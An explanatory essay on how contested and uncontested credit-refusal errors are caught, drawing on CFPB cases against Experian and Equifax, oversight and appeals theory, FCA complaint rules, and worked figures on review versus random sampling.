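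American credit bureaus receive very specific objections, often with documents, but may pass on only a fraction of what the customer wrote. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), filed in its lawsuit against Experian, describes how the company handles disputes, which typically number more than a million a month. Staff first check whether any documents the consumer sent are conclusive enough for Experian to correct the entry itself, but this settles only a minority of disputes.

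For the remaining disputes, Experian fills in a one-page electronic form and sends it to the company that supplied the data. A three-digit code indicates what the consumer disputes. The form sometimes includes a short description, and staff can attach documents. The supplier replies with a two-digit code that means the entry is accurate or that Experian should change or delete it. The two companies typically have no other contact about the dispute.

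Suppose a consumer owed $5,000 and the card issuer agreed to settle for $3,000, but the credit report still shows an unpaid debt. Experian's website has no "settled" option, so the consumer has to choose "paid in full". According to the CFPB, Experian then sends the card issuer a general code for disputes about an account's status or history, although its staff use a settlement code for disputes made by phone or post. An employee at the card issuer who sees only the general code might check that the consumer never paid the full $5,000 and confirm the entry.

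The CFPB also alleges that Experian's staff sometimes fail to attach documents that would prove the consumer right, such as a debt collector's letter confirming full payment, and that Experian accepts the supplier's answer even when it is improbable or illogical. It further alleges that Experian refuses to investigate disputes about "hard inquiries", the searches lenders make when someone applies for credit. If that is true, the applicant with a score of 478 could correctly identify another person's searches and still not get an investigation.

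No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. In October 2025 the judge rejected Experian's request to dismiss the case, and the parties were still gathering evidence when the CFPB last updated its page on the case. According to Goodwin, the CFPB kept this case but dropped six other credit reporting enforcement actions it had begun between 2021 and 2024.

In a January 2025 order, the CFPB found that Equifax had in some instances failed to consider all the relevant information about a dispute. It also found that Equifax had ignored documents that consumers sent, deferred too much to the companies that supplied the data, and let deleted errors return to reports. The CFPB fined Equifax $15 million. Equifax's own systems and the shared platform for dispute forms limited how consumers could describe a dispute, according to Orrick's *CFPB fines credit reporting agency $15M for alleged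 violations* (2025).

A bank's review can fail in the same way. If the bank's reviewer asks the credit bureau whether an entry is correct, and the bureau asks the card issuer, all three may rely on the card issuer's database, where the error began. The customer's letter can then pass through all three companies without anyone comparing it with the issuer's record.

### When software handles the objection

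Software already settles some objections without a person. Credit bureaus, for example, use it to reject batches of complaints that share phrases. AI could also improve reviews by reading a long letter, recognising that the customer is disputing a settlement, attaching the proof and sending a full description instead of a code to the company that supplied the data. An employee with 12 minutes for a case could then use that time to examine the evidence.

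The risk grows if the AI also recommends whether to uphold the refusal. The reviewer is then again checking automated advice, so the doubts raised by the Joint Research Centre's experiment also apply to the review. An AI that reads only the credit report could repeat the original error and give a fluent explanation for it. A bank can reduce this risk by having the reviewer examine the customer's documents and record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

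## What would catch the errors that nobody contests?

A reviewer can correct a contested refusal, but about 97% of the small firms that British banks refused never appealed. Political scientists and economists have studied when complaints are a good way to find mistakes, and their theories help identify the mistakes a lender has to look for on its own.

### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, asked why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's decisions on its own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions and object to them, and steps in mainly when somebody objects. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress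 was sensible to prefer fire alarms, because patrols mostly examine decisions with nothing wrong and still miss most violations.

A bank can catch errors that nobody contests by having an employee check a random sample of decisions after they take effect, whereas review on request only covers decisions that customers contest. If 5% of the bank's refusals are wrong, the employee will read an average of 19 sound refusals for every wrong one.

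Review at the customer's request can catch an error only if the customer notices that something is wrong. Hall and Miler (2008), who studied why legislators intervene in agencies' decisions, attribute to McCubbins and Schwartz the view that aggrieved groups will "invariably" raise the alarm. That is plausible for an industry whose trade association reads every new rule, but less so for a refused applicant, who has one letter and doesn't know any of the other people the bank turned down.

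### Shavell's case for appeals

The economist Steven Shavell made a similar argument about courts in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). He argued that people who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake, so if they decide which cases go to appeal, the higher court can correct many mistakes while hearing only a few cases. The alternative, as Edward Schwartz noted in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, is to make trial courts more accurate, but that means spending more on every trial.

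In *Reply to a Comment* (1996), Shavell set out the conditions under which only people with a real grievance appeal. For someone the court has wronged, an appeal must be worth more than it costs, and for everyone else it must be worth less.

The same reasoning applies to a loan. Suppose a reversed refusal is worth £200 to the applicant, and the reviewer reverses 60% of wrong refusals and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. Contesting is then worth an average of £120 to a wrongly refused applicant and £10 to a rightly refused one. If collecting the documents takes £30 worth of time, only the wrongly refused will contest. If a chatbot cuts that cost to £5, everyone will contest, and the lender would need a fee, such as £50, to deter the rightly refused again. If contesting costs £150, nobody will do it without a subsidy.

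British lenders cannot charge the fee, because the British financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires complaints to be free under *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules*. A bigger problem with the model is that applicants may not know whether their refusal was wrong. If they know only that 5% of refusals are wrong, they will all value a review at £15.50 (5% of £120 plus 95% of £10). All of them will then contest if it costs £15 and none will if it costs £30, so no fee or subsidy will lead only the wrongly refused to contest.

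Shavell was aware of this and included a section in the 1995 article on litigants who are unsure whether the court made an error. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell 2010) repeats that the case for appeals depends on what losing litigants can be expected to know. Someone who has been through a trial, usually with a lawyer, knows far more about how the court decided than a refused applicant knows about a credit score. Even so, about three-quarters of American appeals fail.

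Schwartz also criticised the assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at the trial. If only wronged people appealed, a judge could infer the error from the appeal itself. But a judge who reversed every decision on that basis would soon attract appeals from everyone. Shavell replied that judges would consider it improper to cite the appeal as a reason. A bank's reviewers also need to avoid treating an objection as evidence of an error, because otherwise customers would soon learn that objecting was enough to get a loan.

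Appeals can also prevent errors. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that judges decide more carefully because somebody may appeal, even if few people do. Software has no such incentive, but the managers who approve it might if the bank reports every reversed refusal to them. That gives them a reason to fix the errors customers can see, but does little about the others.

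### A lender with 40,000 refusals

An example covering a year's refusals, with all figures assumed, makes it easier to see how much depends on customers' knowledge. A lender refuses 40,000 applicants, and 2,000 of these refusals (5%) are wrong because the applicant met its lawful criteria. Among the applicants, 5% of those wrongly refused and 2% of those rightly refused contest the decision. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors that reach them.

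The reviewers then read 860 files, 100 of which contain a wrong refusal, and correct 60 of those. That is 3% of all wrong refusals. Even if they corrected all 100, they would reach only 5%.

If the lender instead drew 860 refusals at random, they would include about 43 errors, and the reviewers would correct about 26. So customers' complaints lead to more than twice as many corrections for the same number of files. But the lender could use the random sample to estimate that 5% of its refusals are wrong, give or take 1.5 points, or between about 1,400 and 2,600 a year. For that estimate, it would have to check the sample more thoroughly than usual, since reviewers who overlook 40% of errors would put the rate at 3%.

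If applicants cannot see the error, those wrongly refused and those rightly refused would both contest at the same rate, here 2%. The reviewers would then read 800 files containing 40 wrong refusals, and correct 24 of them. One file in 20 would contain an error, the same as in a random sample, so customers' choice to contest would no longer help reviewers find the errors.

The general formula for the share of contested refusals that are wrong is

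e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

where e is the share of all refusals that are wrong, w is the contest rate among the wrongly refused, and r is the contest rate among the rightly refused. For the visible error, this gives 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.019), or 11.6%. When w equals r, the result is simply e.

| Assumed case | Wrongly refused who contest | Rightly refused who contest | Files reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Share of all 2,000 errors |
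|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 5% | 2% | 860 | 100 | 60 | 3% |
| Visible error, clearer notice | 10% | 4% | 1,720 | 200 | 120 | 6% |
| Invisible error | 2% | 2% | 800 | 40 | 24 | 1.2% |
| Wrongly refused contest less often | 1% | 2% | 780 | 20 | 12 | 0.6% |
| Random sample | n/a | n/a | 860 | 43 | 26 | 1.3% |

The number of errors per file depends on how much larger w is than r, whereas the share of all errors that the lender corrects depends on w and the reviewers' accuracy. A manager can easily confuse these two measures. With the clearer notice, the lender corrects twice as many errors, but reviewers still change the result in only 7% of the files they read.

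Review on request works even less well for wrong approvals. Suppose the same lender also grants 60,000 loans, and the customers cannot afford 1,800 of them. None of those customers asks for a review at the time, so w is zero and review on request corrects none of the errors. A random sample of 860 approvals would include about 26 of the unaffordable loans. Customers may complain later, as many do to the British ombudsman, but by then they have the debt.

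### Which check reaches which error

Several other checks can find errors that no customer has pointed out, and each has its own blind spots.

| Check | Errors it can reach | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second look near the cut-off | Small mistakes that tipped the score | Large mistakes that put the applicant far below the cut-off |
| Random sample of refusals | Common data errors and misapplied rules | Rare faults, and applicants who would have repaid |
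| Random sample of approvals | Loans the customer cannot afford | All wrong refusals |
| Trial approvals | A model that overestimates some applicants' risk | Applicants the lender considers too risky to include |
| Review before execution | Mistakes in the file, before they do harm | Cases the bank did not select |
| Tracing an upheld contest | Everyone affected by the same fault | Faults that nobody has found yet |
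| Complaint by a consumer group | Patterns among the people who contact it | Patterns visible only in the lender's data |
| Inspection by a regulator | Patterns across many customers or lenders | Whatever the lender did not record |

Reviewing refusals near the cut-off can be efficient, because an error that lowers a score by 20 points changes the result only for an applicant who was close to passing. If 5,000 of the 40,000 refusals were within 25 points of the cut-off and contained 800 of the 2,000 errors, reviewers who read all 5,000 would correct 480. At £25 a review, each correction would cost about £260, compared with £358 for the contested refusals and about £830 for the random sample. The lender might avoid human review in most of these cases by buying a report from another credit bureau and having an underwriter read the file only where the two reports differ.

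This would not help the applicant whose score of 478 is 72 points below the cut-off. Another person's bankruptcy or a long list of someone else's credit searches can lower a score by much more than 25 points, so the lender may not look again at the applicants with the worst mistakes in their files.

Reviewing random samples is a slow way to correct individual errors. With these reviewers, the lender would have to read about 33,000 of the 40,000 files to correct half of the wrong refusals. It gains more by finding out what caused the errors in a small sample. It might find that most of them happened because the software misread one employer's payslips, or that few were near the cut-off after all.

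Trial approvals can reveal that a lender is refusing people who would repay, even when their files are accurate. If 200 trial borrowers just below the cut-off repay as reliably as those just above it, the lender can lower the cut-off. It will then accept thousands of people it would otherwise have refused, who would probably never have complained. Applicants it has already refused benefit only if the lender writes to them or they happen to apply again.

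With every check except review before execution, the customer has to live with the decision until it is corrected. That matters most when the decision is hard to reverse, such as refusing a mortgage with a deadline or closing the account that receives someone's wages. If 1,000 of the lender's refusals were mortgages with a deadline, and 5% of these were wrong, reviewers reading all of them in advance would correct 30. At £25 a file, this costs no less per correction than reviewing a random sample, and mortgage files take longer to read, but 30 buyers might keep their houses as a result.

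### From one contested refusal to everyone with the same fault

A contested refusal can lead to many more corrections if the bank looks for the cause of the mistake. Suppose a single software fault causes 600 of the lender's 2,000 wrong refusals. About 30 of those applicants will contest, and reviewers will correct 18 of the refusals. If the lender then traces the fault and reruns the affected applications, it can correct all 600, ten times as many as all its reviews corrected that year. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which deals with government systems, also lists finding systemic errors as a benefit of letting people challenge individual decisions.

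The lender would probably have found a fault of that size in a random sample of 860 files too, since the sample would include about 13 of the 600 cases. Complaints are better at exposing small faults that customers can see. If a credit bureau attributes other people's debts to ten applicants and each has a 5% chance of contesting, there is a 40% chance that at least one will, but only about a 20% chance that the sample includes any of them.

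In Britain, the FCA requires firms that handle complaints to take reasonable steps to find and remedy recurring or systemic problems, for example by analysing what caused individual complaints and whether the same cause affects other products. Its guidance is that firms should also consider customers who may have lost out but have not complained, and whether to contact them. A refused loan can fall under these rules, because the FCA's definition of a complaint includes dissatisfaction about a failure to provide a financial service. However, the person must also allege financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. An applicant who only sends in another payslip and asks the bank to look again may not have made a complaint, so the bank might leave the case out of its analysis.

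The FCA's *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026) describes a firm that lost most of a series of similar cases at the ombudsman. The firm then offered redress to customers who already had complaints open, but did not look for others with the same problem, although the sums were significant. Another firm left out former customers without trying to contact them. In a better example, an insurer first planned to compensate only people affected after it noticed a pricing error, but then worked out when the error had begun and included everyone affected from that date.

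The FCA also compares two ways of paying redress. A firm can include all affected customers unless they decline ("opt-out") or only those who reply to its letter ("opt-in"). The FCA expects opt-out schemes to reach more people, because inertia, lack of awareness or vulnerability will keep some customers from replying. An opt-in scheme therefore shares some of the weaknesses of review on request, although the customer no longer has to find the error.

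A wrong refusal is harder to put right in this way than an excessive charge. A bank can refund £40 without asking the customer, but it can hardly pay out a loan to someone who applied last year and has since borrowed elsewhere. It can instead correct its records, tell the applicant what happened, offer a new decision and consider compensation for any extra interest they paid.

Firms don't always trace complaints to their causes. The FCA reviewed documents from 40 firms for *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024). Most had a procedure for analysing causes, but some seemed to treat completing the analysis as the goal, and many that made changes did not show whether the changes had worked. The FCA also warned that complaints can be an incomplete guide for smaller firms, which receive few of them, and suggested that these firms listen to some customer calls or examine a few completed cases.

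The review uses a declined loan to illustrate the "five whys", a technique of asking "why?" five times to find the root of a problem. The customer's credit score was too low, but the customer had expected to qualify because the lender's marketing suggested that income would count. The remaining questions trace the problem to the lender's failure to test its marketing. Nobody in the example asks whether the score was right. If the score was low because of another person's debts, the lender would make its marketing clearer, but the refusal would still be wrong.

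Since June 2026, guidance in the FCA's *Redress Reforms Instrument 2026* (2026) has listed circumstances that firms should report to the regulator. They include problems that may harm at least 40% of a product's customers, cost £10 million in redress, or cause two or more consumers to lose over £10,000 each. A firm should also report a rise in complaints that it thinks points to a systemic problem. The assumed lender's 2,000 wrong refusals could easily stay below all these thresholds. Redress would reach £10 million only if it averaged £5,000 per refusal, and complaints would not rise if applicants could not see the error. The list is not exhaustive, and firms must also report other serious matters, but they can report only the problems they know about.

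### People who never reach the underwriter

A bank can employ careful underwriters and still refuse many applicants without any person looking at their applications. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) examined how Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions made in several stages, some by software and some by people. One of their concerns is that a process can have adequate human input overall while software alone decides for a particular group.

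The share of all applications that a person reads can be misleading. The assumed lender receives 100,000 applications, and its software refuses 30,000 of them for low scores. Underwriters read the other 70,000, approve 60,000 and refuse 10,000. The lender can truthfully report that a person reads 70% of its applications, even though nobody read 30,000 of the 40,000 it refused (75%).

Binns and Veale also point out that early automated steps can rule out later outcomes even if a person makes the final decision. A comparison website may tell someone that a lender is unlikely to accept them, so they never apply. The lender then has no refusal to review, sample or explain. This makes it hard to say where the decision happened, and whether to judge its importance by its possible effects on people in general or its actual effect on this person. Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for Jotwell, thought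 the law's focus on the final step was perhaps the most significant problem. The Court of Justice has since dealt with part of that problem in the SCHUFA judgment, but only where the lender draws strongly on a score.

The same problem arises in recruitment. Employers told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, that managers looked at applicants' automated scores and decided themselves who went on to the next stage. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that the tools were in practice making solely automated decisions. A rejected candidate would have had trouble discovering this, because the rejection looks the same whether or not a manager read the application.

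To catch errors at an early stage, a lender has to sample from everyone who left the process at that stage, including people who gave up or whom the software steered away. A sample of underwriters' decisions would include none of these people.

### Complaints by groups and inspection by regulators

Consumer organisations can notice patterns that no single customer could, as when a debt adviser sees five clients refused for the same odd reason. In Britain, designated consumer bodies can send the FCA a "super-complaint" about a feature of a market that seems to harm consumers significantly. They don't need a particular customer's case, and the FCA has 90 days to respond. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on behalf of people who authorise them, and EU countries can choose to let them act without that authorisation.

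Courts can also hear many people's claims together. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) argues that some injuries caused by AI can be shown statistically only for a group, and that joint claims make it possible to prove and remedy the harm for the group as a whole. Statistics may show that a lender wrongly refused about 200 of 1,000 people without showing which 200. A court could still order the lender to change its model or compensate the group.

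Group complaints are still fire alarms, although professionals raise them, because the group needs some first sign of trouble and the people who contact it are not a random sample. Kaminski and Malgieri's *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* describes a shift in privacy and AI law towards involving affected groups in how organisations govern these systems. For a lender, this could mean asking debt advisers what to test before it introduces a new model, so that they can raise concerns before anyone is refused.

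A regulator can demand the files of customers who never complained, as the Massachusetts attorney general could in the case of the student lender Earnest. It could also send the same 1,000 test applications to every lender's system and ask lenders with unusual results to explain them. This test would expose a fault in one lender's software, but not a bias that all lenders share.

Inspection has the weaknesses that McCubbins and Schwartz saw in "police patrol" oversight. Inspectors visit occasionally, read a small share of the files and depend on what the bank recorded. A bank can check a sample of its own decisions every month at much lower cost, but it has less reason to look for mistakes that it would have to pay for. Inspectors may therefore do more good by checking that the bank samples honestly than by looking for wrong refusals.

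### What a hearing gives the customer

Defenders of the right to contest would object to judging it by how many errors it corrects per file. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose such a right for the United States, covering decisions such as loans and university admissions. They base it on due process, the principle that people are entitled to notice and a fair hearing when an authority decides against them. They want it in addition to rules for whole systems, which had been the main focus of American proposals.

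On this view, a person who loses something important is owed reasons and a chance to answer them, even if the decision was right. Reviewing the 760 rightly refused applicants who contested in the worked example was therefore worthwhile, because each could tell their side to someone with the power to change the result. When a bank reviews a random sample of decisions, the applicants may never learn that anyone looked at their files. They cannot explain a gap in their income, and the bank alone decides what counts as an error. A right to contest also lets a customer insist on an answer when the bank would prefer not to look.

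How much this helps depends on what the right includes. Kaminski and Urban distinguish forms of contestation by whether they rely on precise rules or general standards, and by whether they emphasise procedure or also give people substantive rights. For example, a ten-day deadline is a precise rule, while a duty to review a case "meaningfully" is a standard. If applicants have only procedural rights, a reviewer can hear their case carefully but still not be allowed to depart from the cut-off.

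Critics reply that the right to contest shifts much of the work of finding the bank's errors onto customers it has just refused. If each of the 860 applicants spends three hours on letters and documents, they spend 2,580 hours in total, or 43 hours for every correction. Reviewers who take 12 minutes over each file spend 172 hours.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* argues that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes, a finding it traces to a 1954 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl. This objection applies to reviewers who override an accurate score, but not to those who remove someone else's debts from a customer's file.

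Kaminski and Urban can accept much of the criticism about the burden on customers, because they do not propose the right to contest as a substitute for checking the system. A bank can also look for errors itself and still let customers respond. If it finds a doubtful refusal in a sample, or a fault that affected 600 applicants, it can tell them what it found, invite them to add evidence and have a person decide again. Customers would not have to discover the mistake themselves, though some will not reply.
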